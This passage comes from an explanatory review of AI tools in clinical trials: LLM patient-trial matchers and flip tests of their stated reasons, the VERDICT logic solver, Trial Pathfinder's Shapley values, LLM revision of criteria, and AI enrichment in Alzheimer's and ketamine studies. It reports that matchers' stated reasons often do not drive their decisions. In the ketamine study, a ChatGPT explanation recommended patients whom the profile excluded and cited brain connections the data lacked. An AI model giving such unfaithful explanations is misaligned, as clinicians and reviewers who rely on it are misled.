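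A decision may fail to flip even when the model's stated reason was real, because that reason was one of several, as with Mr Hale, and the model left out the others. This could partly explain ZSPM's low rate. The researchers counted only obstacles that the record clearly showed, so a patient whom the matcher had also rejected for missing information would stay rejected. A flip doesn't fully prove that the stated reason drove the decision, since an edit that makes someone look healthier might change the decision for a different reason.

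In the sample the clinician reviewed, about 80% of the edits were valid across all the systems tested. Correcting for the invalid edits raises some rates and lowers others, but even the best matcher kept its decision in more than a quarter of cases. The researchers tested only rejections, so these figures do not show whether the reasons for accepting patients are any more reliable.

Fang and colleagues also edited records. They took trials that clinicians had recommended and changed one fact about the patient, such as the stage of the cancer, to make the match impossible. TrialGPT 2.0's fit scores dropped markedly for every type of fact they changed. This shows that the scores respond to important facts chosen by the researchers, but a flip test would be needed to show whether the facts in the software's written reasons produced a particular score.

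### Checking a decision and learning why the model made it

A reason that fails the flip test can still be useful. If Mr Hale's filtration rate is 38 and the protocol requires 45, he does not qualify, whatever led the model to reject him. Comparing the two numbers is the kind of quick check that Fok and Weld recommend, and TrialGPT's sentence numbers make it easier.

A check like this covers only the cited passage. If a more recent test elsewhere in Mr Hale's notes gave a rate of 52, the rejection would be wrong even though 38 was quoted accurately. The coordinator would also have to look for the latest result.

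Other people need to know why the model decided as it did, and for them a plausible reason with an accurate quotation is not enough. A developer may want to correct a pattern of wrong rejections, and a sponsor may want to know which criterion excludes the most people. Suppose the model cites kidney function in 100 rejections, and the sponsor relaxes that criterion so that all 100 patients meet it. If the flip rate is 50%, the model will still reject about half of them.

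The same applies to a patient who asks what would have to change for him to be eligible. The coordinator can tell him that the protocol requires a filtration rate of 45, but should not promise that the software will accept him once he reaches it.

### What to do when the record is silent

Most records lack information on some criteria, and matchers handle the gaps differently. The Stanford group gives the example of a 65-year-old man with signs of a blood clot in the lung after a hip replacement. ZSPM rejected him for a trial because his notes lacked several test results and a scan confirming the clot. VERDICT, the group's own system, accepted him because he was over 18 and nothing ruled him out, and listed 12 items to confirm at a visit. The reference answer was "eligible", but staff given that list would still have to do most of the screening.

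When a fact is missing that staff could normally obtain during screening, TrialGPT 2.0 lowers its confidence estimate but does not automatically count the absence against the patient. In the National Cancer Institute study, however, it agreed with the consensus on only 27 of the 59 judgements in the middle category, where further information could change the patient's eligibility.

A hospital could set explicit rules, for example that the software should assume a patient does not have a disease the notes never mention. Ordinary matchers do not follow such rules reliably. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* reports how often two of them, each run on GPT-5 and on the smaller GPT-5-mini, reached the decision that a set of rules required:

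| Help given to the matcher | Decisions that followed the rules |
|---|---|
| None | 63–70% |
| The rules, in writing | 65–68% |
| The rules, plus a verified list of conditions and known facts | 69–72% |
| The same, with the rules already applied to each condition | 71–81% |

Writing the rules into the prompt made almost no difference. In the last row, the matcher only had to combine values that were already filled in, but it still made the wrong decision in roughly a fifth to more than a quarter of cases. Two patients with the same gap in their records could therefore get different answers.

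Experts don't always agree on missing information either. A clinician checked 32 of the study's reference answers, a sample weighted towards difficult cases, and at first disagreed with 15. After reading the arguments for the reference answers, the clinician called ten of the 15 ambiguous. The question was usually whether to count a required fact missing from the notes against the patient or leave it to be checked at the screening visit.

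The choice affects fairness. A strict rule rejects more people with sparse records, which the Stanford group notes are linked to language, insurance and interrupted care. A lenient rule sends staff more people who turn out not to qualify, but staff can correct those mistakes.

TrialTriage avoids some of this guesswork by asking the investigator for missing facts. The order of the questions would matter for a patient like Mr Hale. His HbA1c is irrelevant while his filtration rate of 38 rules him out, but it decides his eligibility if a newer kidney test gives 52. A system that asks only for facts that could change the decision would save the investigator time and still fill gaps in the record with the investigator's knowledge. The investigator would still need to know the answer or be able to order the test.

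### Letting a logic solver decide

VERDICT limits what the language model does. The model translates the trial's criteria into precise conditions and looks up each one in the patient's record. If the record has no answer, the model applies the hospital's rules on missing data, and if those do not settle the matter, the condition stays open. Mr Hale's case would look like this:

| Condition | Value | Where it came from |
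|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 75 | 62 | Record |
| Filtration rate at least 45 | 38 | Record |
| No heart attack in six months | None | Hospital's rule |
| HbA1c at least 7% | Unknown | Still open |

A logic solver then makes the decision. This is a conventional program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together. It can assign any value to an open condition, but a filtration rate of 38 cannot satisfy "at least 45", so it rejects Mr Hale. A further calculation finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision, which here is the filtration rate alone. If the rate were 52, the solver would accept him and list his HbA1c for confirmation. Finally, a language model puts the result into ordinary prose.

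Within this formal version of the case, the reasons are faithful by design because the solver derives both the decision and the deciding facts from the same conditions, so changing those facts must reverse the decision. This does not guarantee that the facts match the original documents. If the language model took the 38 from an old note and overlooked a newer result of 52, VERDICT would wrongly reject Mr Hale, but its explanation would still be faithful to the formal case and pass the flip test.

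Another language model audited the translation of 348 criteria and found mistakes in 20, including mishandled negatives and omitted conditions. In at least four of the 40 trials, VERDICT also lost part of a numerical range, for example by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18".

On one set of 363 patient–trial pairs, VERDICT's answer differed from the reference answer in 59. The researchers traced 10 of these errors to the translation and 31 to missing information that VERDICT had filled in differently from the reference. The solver removes errors of logic, but most of the 59 arose before it ran.

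To test the whole system, the researchers edited the written records and had VERDICT translate them again. Its decision flipped in 84.3% of cases, more often than any ordinary matcher's. However, the clinician found only seven of the 15 edits checked for VERDICT to be valid, so the evidence for this figure is weak. After correction, the rate is 80.9% (confidence interval 56% to 95%). The interval for the best ordinary matcher is 65% to 82%, so the size of VERDICT's advantage is uncertain.

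VERDICT's advantage in accuracy is smaller. On a set of 552 pairs, VERDICT with GPT-4.1 agreed with the reference answer 90.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the best ordinary matcher. The reference answers came from a panel of five differently worded GPT-5 prompts. The patients in both sets were invented, and the typical record in the larger set was only about 70 words long. Patients in RECTIFIER's test had an average of 120 notes each, which makes finding the right fact much harder.

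Clinicians also tended to prefer VERDICT's explanations. In 16 comparisons with ZSPM, the reviewing clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation 13 times and called the other three a tie. In another 16 comparisons with the single-prompt matcher, VERDICT won 11, tied two and lost three. The samples were small, and the clinicians who reviewed material for the study were among its co-authors.

The preference also had little to do with whether the decision was right. In four of the comparisons, ZSPM agreed with the reference answer and VERDICT did not, yet the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in three and called the fourth a tie. A clear account of the logic helps a reviewer find mistakes, but it can also make a wrong decision more persuasive.

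*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* acknowledges that reviewers may look less carefully at the evidence because the reasoning looks like a formal proof. It recommends displaying the extracted evidence at least as prominently as the solver's result. For Mr Hale, the screen should show the figure of 38 next to its date and the note it came from, so the coordinator can see whether it is his latest result.

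## Setting eligibility criteria: Trial Pathfinder and Shapley values

Software that matches patients to trials cannot enrol anyone the protocol excludes. Professional bodies have argued since at least 2017 that many exclusions are stricter than necessary. Trial Pathfinder, a program from Stanford University and the drug company Genentech, tests this by re-running completed trials on medical records with some criteria removed. Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (Nature, 2021). They found that looser criteria would have doubled the number of eligible patients without making the drugs look less effective. Researchers studying other diseases have since had trouble reproducing even the original trials' results.

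### Re-running lung cancer trials

Liu and colleagues used the records of 61,094 US patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer from a database run by Flatiron Health. Eight in ten people with the disease did not qualify for drug trials, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021).

To re-run a trial, the program finds patients who took either the trial's drug or its comparison treatment. It turns each criterion into a check on the patient's record, such as whether the platelet count was above the protocol's limit when treatment began. The patients who pass every check form a simulated trial, and the program calculates the hazard ratio for death between the two treatments. It then repeats the calculation with other sets of criteria.

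Doctors chose the treatments rather than assigning them at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Studies of this kind correct for this by weighting patients. If 20% of patients with a certain age, cancer stage and medical history got the drug, each one who got it counts as five patients and each one who did not counts as 1.25. After weighting, both groups have the same mix of recorded characteristics.

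*Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that only about 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the original trials' criteria. Dropping the criteria that did not help doubled the eligible pool and lowered the hazard ratio by an average of 0.05, so the drugs looked slightly more effective. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes the change as an increase of 0.05, which is probably a mistake, because the method drops criteria that raise the hazard ratio.

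The team also looked at 22 earlier cancer trials with more than 11,500 participants. Eligibility criteria varied between trials of the same cancer at the same stage, and Zou told Stanford HAI that sponsors had sometimes copied them from previous studies. About the same share of participants withdrew because of side effects in strict and looser trials. This is only limited reassurance about safety, because withdrawals are a crude measure of harm and even the looser trials excluded many patients.

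### The Shapley value of a criterion

Trial Pathfinder scores each criterion by its Shapley value, here its average contribution to the hazard ratio over every order of adding the criteria. For criterion i, the formula is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ HR(S and i) − HR(S) ]

Here n is the number of criteria, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. |S| is the number of criteria in the set, and HR(S) is the hazard ratio among patients who meet all of them. The second bracket is the change when i joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the criteria in S come before i. (The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)

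In an invented example, criterion A requires patients to be able to look after themselves, and criterion B requires a minimum platelet count.

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.78 |
| B only | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.79 |

If A comes first, it changes the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.78, contributing −0.02. B then changes it to 0.79, contributing +0.01. If B comes first, it contributes +0.02, and A then contributes −0.03. The averages are −0.025 for A and +0.015 for B. They add up to −0.01, the total change from 0.80 to 0.79.

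A lower hazard ratio favours the drug, so A makes the benefit easier to see and B makes it harder. B also excludes patients, so it is the candidate for removal. The team would still need to check the effect of removing it. Without B, the hazard ratio falls from 0.79 to 0.78. This change of 0.01 is smaller than B's Shapley value of 0.015 because the Shapley value also averages in B's effect when A is absent.

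Two criteria give only four sets to test, but 21 give about 2.1 million, so software can estimate the average from a random sample of orders instead of testing every set.

### Why the values suit a design team

The Shapley value of a criterion bears directly on a design team's decision about whether to keep it. A value of +0.015 for B means that the drug looked less effective in these records when B was applied. By contrast, the clinicians in Jabbour's study could see that a model had relied on bone density, but still had to work out what this meant for the patient's diagnosis. The choice of reference can change how a diagnostic model's inputs are ranked, but here there is a fairly natural choice, a trial with none of the criteria under study.

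The team can also dispute one value without rejecting the rest. A haematologist might object that the drug causes bleeding, so the platelet limit has to stay. A statistician might ask how many patients had a recorded platelet count, or re-run the analysis with a lower limit. Unlike a nurse with one record on the screen, they have weeks to do this and the data they need.

The number of patients each criterion excludes also matters. *Data-driven trial design* (Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, that started with 2,600 patients who had taken the drug dupilumab. Excluding people with other lung diseases left 370. Excluding people who had had certain operations removed nobody, so dropping that criterion would add nobody from this group, whatever the criterion's Shapley value.

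Some teams would rather adjust a limit than delete it. ConcertAI's *Cohort optimizer, a software solution that uses real-world data and AI* describes a commercial tool that relaxes or tightens criteria based on how the user prioritizes the group's size, survival and diversity. A sponsor that prioritized survival could end up with a healthier group and results that apply to fewer patients.

### Replications in other diseases

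In a Sanofi-funded study, *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (2024), Jreich, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to nine completed trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They used two databases, Flatiron Health and Optum, and recalculated every Shapley value on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to see how much it varied. They marked a criterion for removal if it excluded at least 5% of patients and its Shapley value was −0.01 or higher.

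The gains were smaller than in lung cancer. With the Flatiron records, the method removed an average of two criteria per trial and added 47 patients to an average of 239, an increase of about 20%.

The two databases also led to different advice. In eight of the nine trials, the Flatiron data supported keeping a limit on patients' level of disability, but Optum had no disability scores. The Flatiron evidence was itself incomplete, because about 40% of patients had no recorded score and the researchers counted them as eligible. The Optum data supported admitting people with HIV or earlier heart problems in five of the eight trials where the researchers could test this, while the Flatiron data gave no clear answer on either.

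Their cut-off of −0.01 can also remove useful criteria when they overlap. Suppose two criteria exclude exactly the same frail patients and together lower the hazard ratio by 0.016. Each gets a value of −0.008, so the rule would remove both, and the trial would lose the whole 0.016 reduction. Jreich and colleagues suggest that assessing groups of criteria together might be more robust.

Makgoeng and colleagues, who work for Pfizer, extended the method to dupilumab in asthma and COPD. They measured the yearly rate of flare-ups on the drug divided by the rate on standard treatment. The next table compares the results of both of their trials and three of the myeloma trials with those from patient records. The myeloma figures are hazard ratios for cancer progression or death, from Flatiron data. For both measures, a ratio below 1 favours the drug.

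| Trial | Real trial | Records, original criteria | Records, after removing criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOREAS (COPD) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| QUEST (asthma) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| POLLUX (myeloma) | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| ELOQUENT-2 (myeloma) | 0.70 | 1.59 | 1.38 |
| NIMBUS (myeloma) | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.91 |

All nine myeloma drugs did better than the comparison treatment in the real trials. In the Flatiron records, five looked worse than the comparison treatment under the original criteria, although the estimates were imprecise. A method that gets the direction of a drug's effect wrong is hard to trust for advice on which patients to admit.

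For dupilumab, the estimated effect was in the right direction but far too large in COPD. The ratio fell from 0.51 to 0.35 after Makgoeng and colleagues removed criteria, although they write that the estimates changed by less than 10%. A ratio of 0.35 would mean 65% fewer flare-ups, compared with 23% in the real trial. The researchers could reproduce only 29 of the 47 COPD criteria, and the missing ones included the count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The real trial had used that count to pick patients with the kind of inflammation dupilumab treats.

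The method itself also produces part of the improvement from the third column to the fourth. It removes criteria that raised the ratio in a set of records, then recalculates the ratio in the same records. Some of those criteria may have raised the ratio only by chance, so the drug will tend to look better after they are removed even if the change has no real effect. A fairer test would choose the criteria in one group of patients and measure the effect in another.

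The clearest benefit in the Pfizer study was a broader patient pool. In asthma, the number of eligible patients rose from 115,761 to 219,580, and an index of how well they represented patients in routine care rose from 0.116 to 0.579.

### What patient records cannot settle

Weighting corrects only for recorded differences, and the remaining ones, known as confounding, can reverse a result. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Clinical Trial Protocols Using EHR-Derived Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, used Mayo Clinic records to re-run DAPA-HF, a trial of dapagliflozin for heart failure. The hazard ratio for death was 0.83 in the real trial and 1.68 in the records. Doctors may have given the drug mainly to patients who were already doing badly. Chance may also have contributed, because only 149 of the 9,014 patients had taken the drug and the confidence interval ran from 0.83 to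 3.41.

Li and colleagues still used these records to develop eligibility rules, with a different method from Trial Pathfinder's. They split the patients into a group that seemed to benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.20, and one that seemed to be harmed, with a ratio of 6.68. Only 47 people in the first group and 102 in the second had taken dapagliflozin. They also used the same patients' deaths to choose the split, which can create a large gap between the groups even if the drug works equally well for everyone. A sponsor that followed the resulting rules could exclude patients whom the drug helps.

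Makgoeng and colleagues tried to rule out confounding with E-values, which measure how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the whole effect. The E-value for COPD after removing criteria was 5.16, which they consider reassuring. But an E-value rises as the estimate moves away from 1, so the estimate furthest from the real trial's got the highest E-value. Explaining away the whole effect would also take a much stronger confounder than changing the sign of a Shapley value of 0.01, which a weak one could do.

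Records are even less informative about patients who never received the drug. If doctors avoid giving a drug to people with severe kidney disease, weighting the records cannot show how it affects them. The few who did get it were probably fitter than their diagnosis suggests, which could make excluding such patients from a trial look unnecessary.

Patients outside the criteria often do worse. *Clinical Outcomes for Metastatic Renal Cell Carcinoma (mRCC) Patients* found this in kidney cancer, where 39% of patients on one drug combination and 57% on another would not have qualified for the trials that led to approval. Kaur and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues summarise, relaxed limits on organ function and disability across 22 cancers and found modestly worse survival. These findings do not prove that the exclusions are justified, because sicker patients can do worse on any treatment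 and still get the same relative benefit from the drug. But investigators who loosen the criteria should expect more deaths and complications in both groups.

Many criteria exist for safety, which a hazard ratio for survival or progression may not reflect. The asthma and COPD trials both excluded pregnant women, and a Shapley value based on flare-ups does not measure whether the drug could harm a fetus. Three of the nine myeloma trials tested carfilzomib, which can damage the heart, so even though heart patients' cancers responded about as well, that would not be enough to justify admitting those patients. Jreich and colleagues say the final choice of criteria needs a safety analysis, which they did not do. A Chinese lung cancer study planned to cover 50,000 patients and measure each criterion's effect on safety, efficacy and patient numbers. Tundra Space's *Quantitative Evaluation of the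 Impact of Relaxing Eligibility Criteria* lists its planned completion date as June 2026.

Sponsors most need to set criteria when a drug is new, but a new drug has no past patients to analyse. Makgoeng and colleagues recommend the method for treatments that have been on the market long enough to have many users. A sponsor could borrow results from an older drug of the same type, but the new one may have different side effects. The method is therefore better suited to a later trial of an approved drug, or to criteria that sponsors routinely copy from one protocol to the next.

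This may be one reason its influence on actual trials is hard to find. In Siranosian (2022), *A conversation with James Zou*, Zou said only that the findings "may help relax restrictive eligibility criteria". The myeloma, asthma and COPD studies all re-analysed completed trials, and none reports that a protocol changed as a result. Even if criteria have loosened since 2021, Trial Pathfinder is not necessarily the cause. The American Society of Clinical Oncology and Friends of Cancer Research were already recommending that trials admit patients with controlled brain metastases (tumours that have spread to the brain) or poorer kidney function, and the FDA issued similar general advice in 2020.

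### Language models that draft or revise criteria

Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026), in *RECITE*, point out that AutoTrial and a similar system, EC-RAFT, start from a description of the planned trial and learn from existing protocols. A draft from either system can therefore read like a competent protocol but repeat the needless exclusions in existing ones.

RECITE instead revises criteria based on a document that gives reasons for a change. Ro and Abbasi-Asl tested the revision step on 3,116 real amendments. Each language model received a trial's original criteria and the amendment document, and had to produce the new criteria. GPT-4o compared the result with the version the sponsor had adopted. It gave a score from 0 to 4, where 3 means largely equivalent and 4 fully equivalent, and a separate yes-or-no judgment on whether the revision was acceptable.

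| Model | Scored 3 or 4 | Scored 4 | Judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77.0% | 27.8% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.1% | 30.7% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.6% | 37.2% | 38% |

For a protocol, the second column matters more than the first, because a mostly correct revision may still have one wrong threshold. Many of the amendments made only trivial changes to wording. Among the 1,351 with substantial changes, the share of fully equivalent revisions fell to 28.6% for Llama and 19.0% for GPT-4o. Current models may do better than these older ones, but the task was also easier than designing a trial, because the amendment documents already stated what the sponsor had decided to change.

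Ten experts rated 160 of the revisions, mainly to check GPT-4o's judgement. Their scores from 0 to 4 agreed with GPT-4o's about as well as experts agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.69, against 0.53 to 0.82 between experts). The kappa for the yes-or-no verdict was only 0.29, so the low acceptance rates in the table are uncertain. GPT-4o also graded its own revisions along with those of its competitors, which could have biased the results in its favour.

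Ro and Abbasi-Asl also had RECITE search the medical literature for advice on loosening criteria and match it to registered trials. One match was a lung cancer trial with 43 participants. The advice was to admit patients with brain metastases, other cancers or weaker kidneys, and a published analysis had found that this could double the number of eligible patients. RECITE therefore raised its estimate for the trial from 43 to 86, although the trial's kidney limit was already as loose as the advice recommended. Doubling the number of eligible patients would not necessarily double enrolment either. The researchers treat such estimates only as a sign of the likely direction of the effect, and they require investigators and an ethics board to review any revision.

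Experts rated a commercial system more favourably in ConcertAI's *A multi-agent AI system integrating real-world data and competitive intelligence*. The system compares draft criteria with competing trials, treatment records and newly approved drugs, then recommends changes with a reason for each. Two clinical scientists rated its output for 30 cancer trials, and ConcertAI reports 95% agreement between them and the system. Automation bias may have raised that figure, because the scientists were rating recommendations the system had already made.

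One of its recommendations was to lower the minimum kidney function from 45 to 40 millilitres per minute, because competing trials allowed it. A design team can easily check that reason against the other protocols. But this check can't establish whether 40 is safe for patients taking the new drug, and the competing sponsors may also have copied their limits from other trials.

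## Selecting likely responders: Alzheimer's disease and depression trials

Unlike Trial Pathfinder, which widens a trial by dropping eligibility criteria, enrichment narrows it to likely responders. AI models have found promising groups of patients in data from completed Alzheimer's and depression trials. There is less evidence from trials that selected their patients in advance. In one such trial, run by the California company Alto Neuroscience, the depression drug ALTO-100 did no better than placebo.

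### Re-analysing a stopped Alzheimer's trial

The AMARANTH trial tested lanabecestat, which blocks an enzyme the body needs to make amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. According to *Turning failure into success*, the trial enrolled about 2,200 people aged 55 to 85 with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia due to the disease. The drug lowered amyloid but did not slow cognitive decline, and the sponsors stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to succeed.

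Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency in the AMARANTH Alzheimer’s Disease*, asked whether the drug had helped patients whose disease was less advanced. Their model uses three measurements taken before treatment: amyloid on a brain scan, the density of grey matter in a region important for memory, and APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. They trained it on data from 256 people in a separate research study, of whom 100 had stayed well for at least four years and 156 had received a dementia diagnosis at some point.

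The model gives each person an index based on how far their measurements are from those of a typical stable person. The weights are readable, with 0.51 for amyloid, 0.34 for grey matter and 0.15 for APOE4. An index between 0 and 1 predicts slow progression, and an index above 1 predicts rapid progression. The researchers then applied the model to 1,354 AMARANTH patients, and it predicted rapid progression for most of them.

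The main positive result was on CDR-SOB, a clinician's rating of memory, judgement and everyday functioning. The table gives the p-value for each comparison with placebo after two years. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug had no effect.

| Predicted progression | 20 mg | 50 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.68 | 0.016 |
| Rapid | 0.60 | 0.80 |

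Only slow progressors on the higher dose did significantly better than those on placebo. Vaghari and colleagues describe this as a 46% slowing of decline, but the adjusted averages in the paper worsened by 1.03 points on the drug and 2.21 on placebo, which is a 53% slowing.

The result did not hold for ADAS-Cog13, a set of memory and thinking tests that the paper lists as the trial's primary outcome. Slow progressors on 50 mg declined 39% less than those on placebo, but the p-value was 0.37, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Vaghari and colleagues point out that ADAS-Cog may be less sensitive in early disease, which is a reasonable explanation, but the case for the drug still depends on a secondary outcome.

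The analysis is better than many subgroup searches because the researchers built the model and set its cut-offs on other data, and patients within each group had still received the drug or placebo at random. The researchers also tested directly whether the drug's effect on CDR-SOB over time differed between slow and rapid progressors, and found that it did (p < 0.05). This test is necessary because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the drug's effect differs between them.

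The evidence is still fragile. A common safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests. With the four comparisons in the table, the limit would be 0.0125, so the result of 0.016 would narrowly fail. The reported statistics also suggest that the key comparison involved only about 90 people. The researchers began their analysis knowing that the trial had failed, and some of them work for AstraZeneca, which helped develop the drug.

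As further support, Vaghari and colleagues report that 60% of slow progressors on placebo had moved into the rapid group after two years, compared with 44% on 20 mg of lanabecestat and 33% on 50 mg. But amyloid has the largest weight in the index, and lanabecestat lowers amyloid, so the index would improve even if the patient's memory did not. Slow progressors on 20 mg were less likely than those on placebo to move into the rapid group, yet they had no measurable benefit on CDR-SOB.

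### The claimed saving in sample size

Vaghari and colleagues calculate that, for 90% power, a new trial of the 50 mg dose would need 82 patients in each group if it enrolled only slow progressors, and 762 if it enrolled both slow and rapid progressors. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* uses the same trial to argue that AI selection can make dementia trials much smaller.

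The figure of 82 is right only if the true effect in slow progressors is as large as the observed one, 0.51 standard deviations. Effects that stand out in small samples tend to be overestimates. If the true effect is half as large, the trial would need about 325 patients in each group.

A smaller trial also has to screen more people for each one it enrols. Suppose a third of otherwise eligible patients are slow progressors. To enrol 164, the sponsor would have to scan about 490. The Goldilocks paper's cost estimates for basic screening, brain scans and other tests add up to about $9,300 per person. The smaller trial would still be much cheaper than treating and following more than 1,500 patients, provided the effect is real. But with only 82 people on the drug, a side effect that affects one patient in 100 might well not appear.

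### How a search finds groups by chance

The AMARANTH model has three inputs and fixed cut-offs, so it could produce only a few groups. NetraAI, a program from the Canadian company NetraMark, searches hundreds of measurements for groups of patients. Geraci, Qorri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-driven precision clinical trial enrichment*, used it to re-analyse a phase II trial of ketamine in people whose depression had not responded to earlier treatment. The data included 175 psychiatric and other clinical measurements and 185 measurements from brain scans.

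If none of the 360 were related to who responds to ketamine, and a researcher tested each one at the 0.05 level, about 18 (5% of 360) would still pass and look just like real findings.

Testing combinations of measurements makes the problem much worse. NetraAI describes each group of patients with two to four measurements and a range for each. This keeps the description short enough to read, but even a short description can come from a very large search. There are about 7.7 million ways to choose three measurements out of 360. If none of the measurements mattered and someone tested one group for each combination, about 385,000 groups would pass by chance.

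One of researchers' two main defences against false findings is to correct for the number of tests. With 360 separate measurements, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.00014 for each one, which keeps the chance of even one false finding to 5% or less. But in a small trial, most real effects would also miss that threshold.

They can also set aside holdout data, which come from patients not used in the search. On average, only about one of the 18 false findings would pass a second test in new patients. But if the search produced 385,000 false combinations and the researchers tested them all on the holdout data, about 19,000 would pass again. A holdout is convincing only if the researchers test only a few candidates on it and the patients are new.

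### The ketamine analysis

The second condition is a problem for the ketamine study. Its abstract gives the sample size as 63, but the trial had only 33 patients. Each was due to receive ketamine and placebo two weeks apart, in random order, which gives 66 responses, and three of these were unusable. If the researchers split the 63 records at random, a patient's ketamine response can be in the training half and their placebo response in the holdout half, with the same brain scan attached to both.

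NetraAI counted a record as favourable if the person improved on ketamine or failed to improve on placebo. Before any selection, 43 of the 63 records (68%) were favourable. Using the brain scans, the program selected 15 records, of which 12 (80%) were favourable. A random draw of 15 would include at least 12 favourable records about 21% of the time. The result was somewhat stronger with the psychiatric data, where 21 of the 26 selected records (81%) were favourable. A random draw would do at least that well about 6% of the time, but NetraAI searched for its group, so a result this good could arise by chance more often than that.

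Geraci and colleagues report 100% accuracy for a classifier using eight of the brain measurements, but only after they had changed the task. Standard classifiers did poorly at the original task, which was to predict which records were favourable. The new task was to predict which records belonged to NetraAI's group, using the measurements that defined the group. High accuracy on this task shows that the group has a clear boundary, but not that its members respond to ketamine. Geraci and colleagues warn that the 100% figure does not apply to all patients, and they call the findings hypothesis-generating.

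### Readable profiles and the reasons given for them

In a separate analysis, NetraAI searched half of the records for profiles and tested the profiles on the other half. The paper presents two profiles, called Personas.

| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volumes | Lower range in two white-matter regions | Middle to upper range in two grey-matter regions |
| Symptom score (highest in the trial: 3) | Crying, 0 or 1 | Cardiovascular symptoms of anxiety, 0 or 1 |
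| Records in training half | 7 ketamine, 7 placebo | 6 ketamine, 7 placebo |
| Records in holdout half | 4 ketamine, 4 placebo | 6 ketamine, 6 placebo |
| Holdout p-value | 0.029 | 0.048 |

In both profiles, people in the holdout half improved more on ketamine than on placebo. But ketamine did better than placebo in the trial as a whole, so a small group of patients picked at random would often show a difference too. To show that a profile finds people who benefit more than others, the researchers would have to compare the drug's benefit inside and outside the profile, but the published table gives only the benefit inside.

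NetraAI passes each profile to a language model (a version of ChatGPT in this study), which explains the profile in medical terms. For the first profile, the model wrote that ketamine might restore damaged emotional circuits, and recommended the drug for patients with prominent emotional dysregulation. For the second, it recommended ketamine for patients with physical symptoms of anxiety.

Both recommendations conflict with the profiles. The first profile admits only people with low scores for crying, and the second only people with low scores for cardiovascular symptoms of anxiety. Patients the language model described as ideal candidates could therefore fail to qualify. The explanation also refers to connections between brain regions, but the profile contains only the regions' volumes.

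Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can produce a plausible mechanism that the data do not support. They write that the model works from structured data and that clinical experts review its output before use. The mismatch still appears in the published paper. A reviewer could have found it by comparing the explanation with the ranges in the table, but one who checked only whether the explanation made biological sense might well have approved it.

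NetraMark employs several of the authors, and its parent company funded much of the study. According to the paper, the most definitive check would be to test a previously identified profile in a later trial of the same drug, and the company is awaiting results from such a study.

### Patients who would have improved anyway

Even a real subgroup can be useless for choosing who should get a drug. A prognostic factor indicates how patients will do under any treatment, while a predictive factor indicates who will benefit from a particular one. The next table shows invented average improvements on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), the usual outcome measure in depression trials.

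| | Placebo | Drug | Benefit of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic marker: patients with it | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| Prognostic marker: patients without it | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Predictive marker: patients with it | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Predictive marker: patients without it | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Selecting patients by the predictive marker would raise the drug's measured benefit to 8 points, while selecting them by the prognostic marker would leave it at 2. A trial that gives everyone the drug would not show this difference, because with either marker, patients who have it would improve by 14 points and those who don't by 8. Repeating the trial in new patients would not help, because a prognostic marker would predict their improvement too. A holdout protects against chance findings, but telling the two kinds of marker apart requires a comparison group.

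The AMARANTH model was originally prognostic, since its developers trained it to forecast decline. The claim that slow progressors benefit more from lanabecestat is predictive and needs its own evidence, so the direct test of a difference between the groups matters. Alto Neuroscience (2026) described another marker, from an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity), that forecasts improvement in depression across various treatments. Such a marker is little help in choosing a drug, but statisticians can use its forecasts to adjust a trial's results.

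### Choosing patients in advance

Alto's work on ALTO-100 directly tests whether a promising subgroup finding is reliable. In the phase IIa trial, patients with a certain marker improved more on the MADRS than patients without it, according to The Pharma Letter's *Positive results for ALTO-100 in MDD*. Amit Etkin, the company's founder and chief executive, said the results showed that Alto could identify likely responders in advance. But the trial was open-label, so patients knew they were taking the drug, as BioPharma-Reporter's *Alto Neuroscience’s depression drug trial fails at phase 2* (2024) notes. Comparing patients with and without the marker could not show whether it was prognostic or predictive.

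The phase IIb trial enrolled 301 adults with major depression at 34 US sites. Staff measured the marker, which was based on a memory test, before patients were randomised to ALTO-100 or placebo. In October 2024, Alto Neuroscience announced that patients with the marker had not improved significantly more on the MADRS with the drug than with placebo after six weeks. The drug also showed no benefit in the main secondary analyses, and the company's chief medical officer said the trial had not replicated the earlier clinical results.

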